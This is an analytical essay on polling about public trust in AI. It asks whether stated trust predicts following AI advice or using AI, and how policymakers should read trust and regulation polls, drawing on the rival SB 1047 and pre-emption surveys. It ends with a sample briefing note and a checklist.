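None of these experiments paired a national poll's trust question with a behavioural task. Their participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and most answered several questions about one system. A pollster's single question about AI in general is broader and less reliable. A reasonable guess is that answers to it would have a correlation of about 0.2 with following advice.

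With a correlation that low, even a large change in a poll's headline figure might mean little for behaviour. Suppose average trust fell by half a standard deviation. Even if trust caused the whole relationship, reliance would fall by only a tenth of a standard deviation. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the switch rate would drop by less than three points, from about 35% to 32%.

A pollster with an online panel could measure whether stated trust predicts following AI advice, instead of guessing. Respondents would answer the trust question with its usual wording, and later in the survey take a short quiz of perhaps eight factual questions with two options each. For each quiz question, they would choose an answer, see a chatbot's answer and then make a final choice. A quiz suits trust questions about information, like NORC's and Quinnipiac's. A question about willingness to share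 personal data would need a different task.

Some of the chatbot's answers would have to be wrong for the pollster to measure overreliance. The pollster should tell respondents this in advance and show them the correct answers at the end. A small payment for each correct final answer, such as the 10 cents that Srinivasan and Thomason offered, would give people a reason to think, although it might also tempt some to look up the answers.

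Two random splits would make the results much easier to interpret. Half of the respondents could see the same advice described as coming from a person, to check whether trust in AI predicts following AI in particular or just a general readiness to change one's mind. Half could answer the trust question after the quiz, to check whether the order matters. The pollster could also add a short scale about the chatbot in the quiz if there were room. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question version of an established trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on AI, which may differ from what they actually do.

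With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.2 would be about 0.06, before weighting. Splitting the sample in half would widen it to about 0.08 for each half. With eight questions, most people would disagree with the chatbot only a few times, so individual scores would be noisy, as they were for Spillner and colleagues. Averages for large groups, which are what most users of polls need, would be much more precise.

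The pollster should therefore publish the switch rate for each answer to the trust question, separately for correct and incorrect advice. If people who trust AI accept more of its correct answers than other people do, and no more of its wrong ones, higher trust would be associated with better decisions. If they accept more of both, the benefit would depend on how often the chatbot is right.

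## Whether people who say they trust AI use it more

In national surveys, people who trust AI are much more likely to use it. But AI use has grown quickly in places where trust has stayed flat or fallen, so neither figure reliably predicts the other.

### How closely trust and use go together

In November 2025, NORC asked Americans how much they trusted information from AI and how often they used AI in their personal lives. In April, it had already asked about use.

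| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 2% | 14% | 21% |
| Weekly | 73% | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| Occasional | 56% | 12% | 23% | 26% |
| Never | 20% | 43% | 51% | 38% |

About 68% of all users had at least some trust in AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47. Gillespie and colleagues asked different questions, in 47 countries, and found almost the same correlation, 0.48, between trust in AI and how often people use it. Among employees, the correlation between trust in AI for work and use at work was 0.46.

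These correlations are much higher than the 0.2 or so expected between a general trust question and following AI advice in an experiment. One reason is the compatibility principle, since the surveys compare a general attitude with a general habit rather than a single decision. But people also reported both their trust and their use in one sitting, and an AI enthusiast may exaggerate both. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.48 means that trust explains only 23% of the variation in use.

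### Where use rises and trust does not

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. But 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, about the same as before. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction "striking".

Since 51% of Americans had used AI for research and 76% trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever, at least 27% were in both groups (51 + 76 − 100). That is more than half of everyone who had used AI for research. Someone who trusts AI some of the time can sensibly use it and check the answers. The question about use also counted people who had tried it only once.

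The 27% of respondents who said they could hardly ever trust AI's information are not necessarily the same people as the 27% who volunteered that they had never used AI tools. A quarter of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI also chose "hardly ever", and most of them have presumably used it.

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, with increases in every country. But average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7, with a meaningful decline in ten countries. The researchers suggest that people lowered their expectations after seeing AI make mistakes.

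Overall trust in AI can fall while use rises, even if users trust it more than non-users do. Suppose that 54% of employees use AI, and that 80% of users and 40% of non-users trust it, so overall trust is 62%. Two years later, 67% use it, but trust has dropped to 65% among users and 25% among non-users. Overall trust is now 52%, although trust is still 40 points higher among users than among non-users.

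Trust in AI also fell among software developers as more of them used it or planned to. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports results from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI fell from 43% to 33%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a similar fall in trust, from 40% to 29%.

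Our World in Data notes that anyone can take this survey and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The results therefore describe the site's audience more than developers in general. Stack Overflow also sells its archive of human answers to companies that want more trustworthy AI, so doubts about AI's accuracy are good for its business.

The 2025 decline may not have continued. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by the training company Ardan Labs, refers to areas "where confidence is growing". But Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, down from more than 49,000 in 2025, so a change between the two surveys could partly reflect who stopped answering.

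### Whether trust leads to use or use builds trust

Distrust seems to keep few people from using AI at work, although the obvious explanation for the correlation between trust and use is that people use AI because they trust it. Gillespie and colleagues asked the 27% of employees who never use AI at work for their reasons. Most (58%) said AI was not helpful or not needed for their job, and 19% preferred to work without it. Only 12% said they did not trust it, which is about 3% of all employees. In some advanced economies, such as the United States and Australia, 15–20% of non-users gave this reason. Some people who called AI unhelpful may also have meant that it gets things wrong.

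NORC prefers the idea that trust and use reinforce each other, with familiarity building confidence. Its own figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose that everyone who starts using AI, or uses it more often, becomes as trusting as the people already at that level. Overall trust is then the trust rate at each level of use multiplied by the share of adults at that level:

April: 0.14 × 80 + 0.12 × 73 + 0.23 × 56 + 0.51 × 20 ≈ 43%

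November: 0.21 × 80 + 0.16 × 73 + 0.26 × 56 + 0.38 × 20 ≈ 51%

The November result is close to the 50% that NORC reported because the trust rates come from that survey. The April result is a prediction. If using AI had built trust at these rates, about 43% of Americans would have trusted AI's information in April, and trust would have risen roughly eight points by November. If instead the most trusting non-users had started using AI, trust could have been about 50% in April too. NORC asked about trust only in November, but if it had also asked in April, it could have told these two explanations apart, because the margin of error on the change would have been about 6 points.

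Quinnipiac asked about trust twice, and its figure went from 22% to 21%. A rise proportional to the one from 43% to 51% would have taken it from 22% to about 26%, slightly outside its margin of error. But the share who had never used AI fell by only 6 points in Quinnipiac's polls, compared with 13 in NORC's. An effect half as large would have raised Quinnipiac's trust figure by about 2 points, which Quinnipiac could easily have missed.

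Combining the polls this way has other problems. They surveyed different people over different periods and used different answer scales for trust. NORC asked how often people used AI, while Quinnipiac asked whether they had ever used it for each of eight purposes. These results don't show whether the people who began using AI came to trust it more. Quinnipiac's flat figure is therefore only weak evidence against NORC's explanation.

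If using AI builds trust, it may not be because users learn much about AI. In the Rutgers survey of summer 2026, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI. When asked whether 12 statements about it were accurate, they got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Random guessing between two answers would give 50%.

A third factor, such as education, could also make people both trust AI and use it. In NORC's survey, 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives and 61% had at least some trust in its information. Among people with no education beyond high school, the figures were 50% and 41%. But education can't explain much of the gap in trust between users and non-users. If adults were evenly divided between NORC's three education levels and trust depended only on education, 51.5% of users and 47.4% of non-users would trust AI's information, a gap of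 about 4 points. The actual gap is 48 points.

A general liking for new technology might explain more, but NORC did not ask about it. The other factors don't always affect trust and use in the same direction. Americans aged 30 to 44 were about as likely to use AI as those aged 45 to 59 (65% and 66%), but a smaller share had some or a lot of trust in it (42% and 55%).

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. If trust leads to use, people who trust AI more today should use it more in a few months than people who now use it equally often but trust it less. If use builds trust, heavier users should later trust AI more than lighter users who trust it equally today. The six-survey German dataset on American AI users could support such a test, although it excluded people who were unwilling to try AI. A stronger test of whether use builds trust would give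 a random half of a group of non-users free access and help getting started, then compare trust in the two halves.

### When mistakes seem cheap

People who distrust AI may still use it where they can check the answer. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which may help explain why developers kept adopting tools they trusted less. Checking takes time, though. According to The Decoder, most developers spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected.

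This explanation fits the general public less well. In AP-NORC's summer 2026 poll, only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. So most users probably aren't relying on easy checks, though some may find AI's information hard to verify in general but still be able to check the answers they ask for, such as a restaurant's opening hours.

People may also use AI mainly where a mistake would do little harm. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, but only 20% had used it for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. People may be cautious about asking AI for advice, or they may need medical advice less often than they want to look something up.

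In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people act on such advice. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in Britain through Prolific. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers warned everyone to treat the advice with caution, then asked two to three weeks later whether they had followed it.

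In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies, since the chatbot offered suggestions there too. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and even among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following it. If people relied on AI only when little was at risk, these rates should have dropped much more as the stakes rose.

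The 75.6% figure warrants caution. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Those who "followed" the advice may also have already planned to do what it suggested. Most conversations were about fairly ordinary problems, and an AI system, rather than a human expert, judged the stakes of the advice.

The study did not test whether people who trust AI follow more of its advice. More experienced chatbot users did follow it more often, which fits the link between trust and use in the surveys. The clearest predictor was whether people said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice. Their ratings of the advice's safety and value added little to the prediction. This is another reason for pollsters to ask what people plan to do with a particular answer, as well as what they think of AI.

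### Pressure, built-in AI and convenience

Some people may use AI because of pressure at work, whether or not they trust it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it at work. Among employees whose organisations use AI, 54% in advanced economies and 73% in emerging economies said that staff were encouraged to use it.

AI also reaches people through products they already use. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Adoption Is Rising, but Public Trust Is the Real Challenge*, 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, while about 60% read the AI-generated summaries in search results. At least one in ten adults therefore reads these summaries without using a chatbot, and may never have decided to use AI.

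Convenience and privacy can matter more than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but still relied on AI. They worried about looking incompetent in front of a person, and AI let them make mistakes in private. It was also available at any hour. One student who considered AI terrible at mathematics said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The study covered only eight graduate students in computer science, and the researchers did not observe their habits directly.

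A source can influence people even if they trust another one more. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but that the two were equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. Someone who knew only which source people trusted more would not have predicted this result, or that of the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues.

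### Relying on AI at work without checking it

Many people who doubt AI don't always check its answers. If they did, using it without trusting it would be fairly harmless. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often, so "two in three" overstates how many do it regularly. The 66% also seems to cover only employees who use AI. If so, the share of all employees is about 48%, because 27% never use AI at work.

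In the same survey, 56% also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said they rarely did. The true share may be higher, since people don't like to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey.

Americans report similar behaviour outside work. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 adults Morning Consult polled in May 2026 had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. The network's founder, Tammy Haddad, concluded that "adoption is outrunning trust". But some respondents may have skipped the check because they trusted the answer, and others because they were in a hurry or did not much care whether it was right. To test her conclusion, the pollster would need to ask why they did not check, or at least report the result separately for people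 with high and low trust.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

Almost all of these figures depend on people reporting their own use accurately. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) recorded some behaviour directly. The study showed 4,927 Americans the results of nine searches on subjects such as vaccines and gun control, and asked them to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each response was. Some participants saw the information presented as AI-generated, and others saw the same information presented as ordinary search results.

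People trusted the information slightly less when they thought it came from AI, but frequent AI users trusted it more than others did. Participants who reported more trust in the AI results clicked on them more and spent less time on each task. Li and Aral suggest that they evaluated the results less critically. The shorter time supports this, although people in a rush may also give high ratings without much thought. The clicks are harder to interpret because some results linked to references, and someone who opens a reference may be checking the answer.

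The experiment recorded how people behaved on a test page over nine searches, not how much they use AI in everyday life. To measure everyday use, researchers would need logs, which could differ from what people report. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues combined studies of phones, social media and other digital media, and found that self-reported use correlated with logged use at only about 0.38.

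If people reported their AI use as inaccurately as their phone use, the correlation of 0.48 that Gillespie and colleagues found between trust and reported use would be suspiciously high. Even if actual use depended entirely on trust, random errors in the reports would keep the correlation from exceeding 0.38. Anything higher would have to come from bias in the reports, for example if people who like AI overstate how often they use it. Reports of AI use may well be more accurate, since it is easier to remember whether you use a chatbot every week than how many minutes you spend on your phone.

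A pollster could test whether people who say they trust AI use it more by asking a random sample about both, then inviting respondents to share a record of their chatbot activity for the following month. ChatGPT, for example, lets people download their conversation history, and software could count the conversations without anyone reading them. The pollster would then compare trust with both reported and recorded use among the people who agreed. Those who refuse may be the least trusting, so the pollster should also publish how their survey answers differed from those of the people who agreed.

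Logs are also incomplete, because a record from one chatbot leaves out work accounts, other chatbots and the summaries in search results. The record shows only that someone asked a question, so the pollster would still need a follow-up question or a task to learn whether that person acted on the answer.

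## How policymakers should and should not use these polls

Governments often treat low trust in AI as an obstacle to its adoption. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI described lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use, and the British government's 2023 white paper argued that building trust would speed up adoption. The Trump administration has repeatedly called public trust essential to innovation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2025).

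People with different aims can use this argument. The federation opposed a Senate provision that would have withheld some broadband funding from states that kept enforcing their AI laws, warning that the measure could damage public trust. A company could use the same premise to ask for a publicity campaign.

### Whether governments should try to raise trust

The surveys give little support to the claim that distrust is holding back adoption. AI use has risen without a matching rise in trust, and few employees who avoid AI at work give distrust as their reason.

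Even if distrust did hold back adoption, raising trust might be the wrong aim. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that more trust is not a sensible goal in itself. Investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, should have trusted him less. People need to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable, and distrust those who aren't. Institutions should therefore focus on being trustworthy and giving people the evidence to judge for themselves. For AI, that means aiming for appropriate reliance.

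Suppose a government chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and people follow 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They follow 42 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. If an advertising campaign raises the share they follow to 80%, they follow 56 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. If the government instead improves the chatbot until it gets 90 right, and people still follow 60%, they follow 54 correct answers and only 6 wrong ones. A trust poll might show a rise only after the campaign, so policymakers who relied on it could count the campaign as a success and the better chatbot as a failure.

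Public confidence still matters, especially where people can't easily opt out, as when software checks a benefit claim. In 2016, England's health service abandoned care.data, a scheme to collect patients' records from family doctors, after years of public objections. Dreksler and colleagues argue that AI governance risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness if it ignores what people think and feel. That risk is a good reason for policymakers to find out why people object, and then to fix the problem or show them evidence that it is smaller than they fear, but not to raise the poll percentage by whatever means work.

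### "The public demands regulation"

This claim has much better support. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across 47 countries think AI regulation is necessary. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

Regulation can mean many different things, and people support most versions of it. In February, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked Americans whether they favoured each of seven proposals. Support ranged from 74% for letting the government audit AI programs already in use to 86% for labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. A requirement that new programs pass a government-designed test before making important decisions about people had 78% support. Respondents came from opt-in panels and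 read no arguments against the proposals. Because every proposal got about three-quarters support or more, the results are better evidence of general approval of oversight than of the merits of any particular law.

A pollster can make the question harder by stating a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes while 9% said no. Many of those who said yes probably see slower development as a second benefit, so the result is weaker evidence that people would accept a drawback than it appears. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

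Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaign group could correctly report that 77% want AI slowed or stopped, and an industry group could correctly report that 70% did not choose to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

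More people might mind losing ground to China, but two polls of registered voters that mentioned this risk got quite different results. Balara (2025) reports for Fox News that in December 2025, about 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk: 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead, and 23% were not sure. Caution led by about 60 points in the first poll and by 10 in the second, perhaps because more people object to "strict government regulations" than to being careful.

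Even a well-chosen trade-off question leaves out most of what a legislator has to decide. Respondents don't learn whether development would slow by a month or five years, how likely that is, who would lose money, or who would write the standards. Who writes the standards matters because many people who want regulation doubt the regulator. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Yet 80% of the Maryland respondents wanted a new federal agency for AI, so people may want a competent regulator but doubt that they will get one.

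Campaigners often combine such figures with little regard for what each one measures. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that wants more regulation, has a heading about a "large lack of trust in AI". The first two findings under it are about government action to prevent job losses and about slowing development, and neither measures trust.

### Forecasts, targets and rankings

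Polls on trust in AI are a poor basis for forecasting how many people will use a new AI service, because general trust only weakly predicts whether someone follows a particular piece of advice. Officials would learn more from a trial of the service.

Trust is also a bad performance target. A department could meet the target by changing the answer scale, or by persuading people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Small increases are hard to detect. Suppose a government wanted to raise the American figure from Quinnipiac's 21% to 25%. The margin of error on the difference between two polls of Quinnipiac's size is about 4 points, so even if trust rose to 25%, the second poll would show an increase larger than that only about half the time. A department that wants a target could use the system's error rate, the share of mistakes that staff catch, or the time it takes to correct a wrong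 decision.

A minister who wants to know whether national policy is working should compare the country's latest results with its earlier ones and ignore its international rank, because samples and answering habits differ between countries.

### Rival polls on a Californian bill

Two polls on the same bill can give very different results, as they did during the 2024 dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue if a model caused serious harm and the developer had not taken proper precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024).

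AIPI, a pro-regulation group, ran its own poll on SB 1047 in July 2024 (*SB 1047 Survey*). A month later, Rosenblatt (2024) reported the opposite result for the polling firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The memo lists no client, but The American Prospect reported that it was the California Chamber of Commerce's poll, and the Chamber defended the wording. In September, AIPI wrote a third questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, which does not list a funder.

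| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample (online) | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Create an agency to decide how AI models can be developed; expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and proof of compliance; create a state board; allow lawsuits by the attorney general |
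| Arguments for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Red tape could drive companies away and hurt small developers | Companies could leave, taking jobs and investment | It could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
| Side heard last | Opponents | Opponents | Supporters |
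| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's question is clearly the most slanted. The Chamber gave respondents no argument for the bill, did not mention safety, and told them that small startups could face huge fines. But The American Prospect points out that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's text. Just before the question, respondents had read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

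Rosenblatt's summary says voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 may hamper innovation. None of the memo's five questions asked whether voters had that concern, and voters had read about the danger in the pollster's question.

AIPI's July question was fairer but not neutral. It described the bill as a set of precautions against catastrophe, which few people would oppose, and the bill's opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering". AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called the 59% an "overwhelming majority". Later in the same survey, only 47% said their representatives should vote for the bill, and 38% were not sure. A legislator who saw only the 59% would have thought opinion was firmer than it was.

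The joint poll is the most useful of the three because each author had a reason to object to wording that favoured the other side. Its result was close to AIPI's, which suggests the Chamber's poll was the outlier. But AIPI ran both agreeing polls, using similar online samples, and the joint question ended with the supporters' case. Support also looked weaker as respondents considered more of the debate. When they weighed a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they saw which public figures were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

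A California legislator could reasonably have concluded from the polls that most voters liked the idea of safety rules for large AI developers. But the polls could not show that voters had a settled view of SB 1047, since most answers probably depended on a description respondents had just read.

### The same pollster, two answers on state laws

SB 1047's opponents could attribute the different poll results to different pollsters. In the more recent fight over pre-emption, in which Congress or the president tries to stop states from making their own AI laws, both sides hired Morning Consult, which interviewed registered voters for them less than four weeks apart. The choice of pollster therefore can't explain why those results differed.

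The first client was TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants one national policy. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from late November, 71% of respondents chose a single national development policy and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own" policies. When they were given the same choice after a long series of questions, most of which stressed the drawbacks of state laws or the danger of falling behind China, 75% chose the national policy. TechNet used the higher figure as the headline of *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025).

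The second client was the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that in December, 57% thought states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, 24% thought the government should prohibit this so that companies don't face a patchwork of rules, and 18% were not sure. The question began with the statement that President Trump had just signed an order restricting state laws, which may have led some people to answer according to their view of Trump.

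These results can be reconciled, because someone can want a national policy and still want states to be able to add to it. TechNet's own poll supports this reading, since 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could still allow states to address their residents' concerns. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted both state and federal regulators involved. Neither side's main question offered both as an option.

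The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws, surveyed voters with YouGov in November 2025. Its *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% opposed adding a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI, and 19% supported it. Some opponents may have disliked putting an AI measure in a military bill. The institute claims that "majorities across parties" opposed the provision, but only 43% of Trump voters did, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

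The dispute continued in 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The same day, The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% of voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. Supporters of the draft would probably not say it "weakens" those laws, so anyone citing these figures should read the full questions first.

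### What the polls can support

Polls are most useful when a pollster repeats an identical question. The share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. This five-point rise is slightly more than the margin of error of about 4 points, though part of it came from fewer people having no opinion. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, after two years of improvement. A policymaker can use such trends without deciding what the "true" level of trust is.

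Polls can also identify groups with different concerns. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two parties gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries. A legislator looking for votes from both parties would do better to start with human control and worker protection.

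Comparisons between specific uses or proposals within one survey are fairly safe, because the sample and the answer scale are the same. The Maryland survey found 86% support for labelling deepfakes and 74% for audits. If the first figure is inflated, the second presumably is too, so it is reasonable to conclude that labelling is more popular.

Support for a policy is different from the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 47% said that a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. AI has since become more prominent in elections. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) discusses AI questions on the ballot and AI's role in voters' decisions in November 2026, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)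 reports that data centres featured prominently in major races. To measure salience, pollsters should ask people to name the country's most important issues without mentioning AI first.

### Acting on a mood of uncertain size

Policymakers don't always need an exact figure. The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast varies a lot between polls. It was about half of voters in a September 2026 poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), 57% in Blue Rose Research (2026), 60% in a Fox News poll, 64% in an AP-NORC poll, and 71% in a YouGov poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Three of these polls have a published figure for "too slowly", and it was between 2% and 8%.

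Policymakers can ask whether their decision would change if the true figure were at either end of that range. A government that says it is speeding up AI development because the public wants it to would be wrong whether the figure were 50% or 71%. A government deciding whether to hold a referendum on a pause would need a much better estimate.

Policymakers should not use wording effects as a reason to ignore public unease about AI, which appears in surveys by a university, a conservative broadcaster and a non-profit research organisation. People who will live with a technology are entitled to a say in it even if they can't explain how it works, and their worries about jobs or surveillance may be well founded. But public unease can't settle technical questions, such as whether a safety test detects dangerous behaviour, or establish which policy to adopt. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and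 Data Centers* tested two replies to the case for building more data centres. A promise to protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies pay their share had a net score of +44, while a call to slow or stop construction scored +4. People who are unhappy with the pace of AI may prefer conditions on data centres to a halt in construction.

### What to add to an opinion poll

Pollsters asking about a specific proposal, such as software that flags suspicious benefit claims, should describe the software, say whether a person makes the final decision, and ask what respondents would want if the software made a mistake about them.

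A trade-off question should name a drawback that people care about and vary its size. A pollster could ask whether new medical AI should have to pass an independent safety test if that delayed it by one month, one year or three years, showing each respondent one delay at random. With 1,200 respondents, about 400 would see each version, and the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about 7 points. If support fell from 85% at one month to 45% at three years, a legislator would learn how much delay the public might accept. If support hardly changed, respondents were probably expressing general approval of safety.

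Deliberative methods go further by giving people time to learn. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. TechNet also repeated its main question after people had "learned more", but it gave them mostly one side of the argument and no chance to discuss it. The rise from 71% to 75% therefore can't show what people would think after hearing both sides.

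Citizens' juries and assemblies are smaller or longer versions of this idea, and participants usually agree on recommendations or vote. In 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for healthcare, but valued explanations at least as highly for recruitment and criminal justice. An ordinary poll would probably have found that people want AI to be both accurate and explainable.

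The jurors' reasons are more useful than their vote percentages, which are not a good estimate of national opinion. Even a perfectly random sample of 36 people would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and people willing to spend five days discussing AI are unusual. A government could use a jury to discover which considerations matter, and then a large survey to find out how widely people share them.

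### A worked briefing note

Suppose a state agency is planning a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. An official drafts this sentence for the director: "76% of Americans don't trust AI, so we must raise trust before we launch."

The 76% comes from Quinnipiac's March 2026 question about information generated by AI, and it includes people who said they can trust that information "only some of the time". Quinnipiac found 75% the year before, so there is no sign of a recent collapse in trust. The second half of the sentence does not follow from the first, because Quinnipiac did not ask about a benefits chatbot.

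A defensible sentence would be: "About one in five American adults say they can trust information from AI most of the time or more, and that share barely changed between 2025 and 2026." The full note could read:

> In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults by telephone how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI. Most or almost all of the time was the answer for 21%, only some of the time for 49% and hardly ever for 27%. The margin of error was 3.3 points, and the results were similar in April 2025. When polls measure how strongly people trust AI's information, instead of how often, about half report at least some trust. The Quinnipiac poll did not cover government services, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would use our chatbot or believe its answers. Before launch, we should measure the chatbot's error rate, test it with claimants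 and ask them what would worry them. We should publish the results and keep a telephone line open for people who prefer to speak to a person.

The note shows the director that the poll supports caution about the chatbot's answers but gives no reason to delay the launch for a trust campaign.

### Checklist

Before using a poll in a policy document:

1. Find the full question and answer options. If the pollster hasn't published them, leave the figure out.
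2. Write down who paid for the poll and what result they wanted.
3. Look for a poll paid for by the other side, and compare the two questionnaires.
4. Name what people were judging: AI's information, a particular use, a company, or a law.
5. If the question stated a trade-off, check whether respondents would have seen it as a cost.
6. Give the date, the sample, the margin of error and the share with no opinion.
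7. Claim a trend only if the question stayed the same and the change exceeds its margin of error.
8. Ask whether the decision would change if the figure were 15 points higher or lower. If it would, commission a better question.
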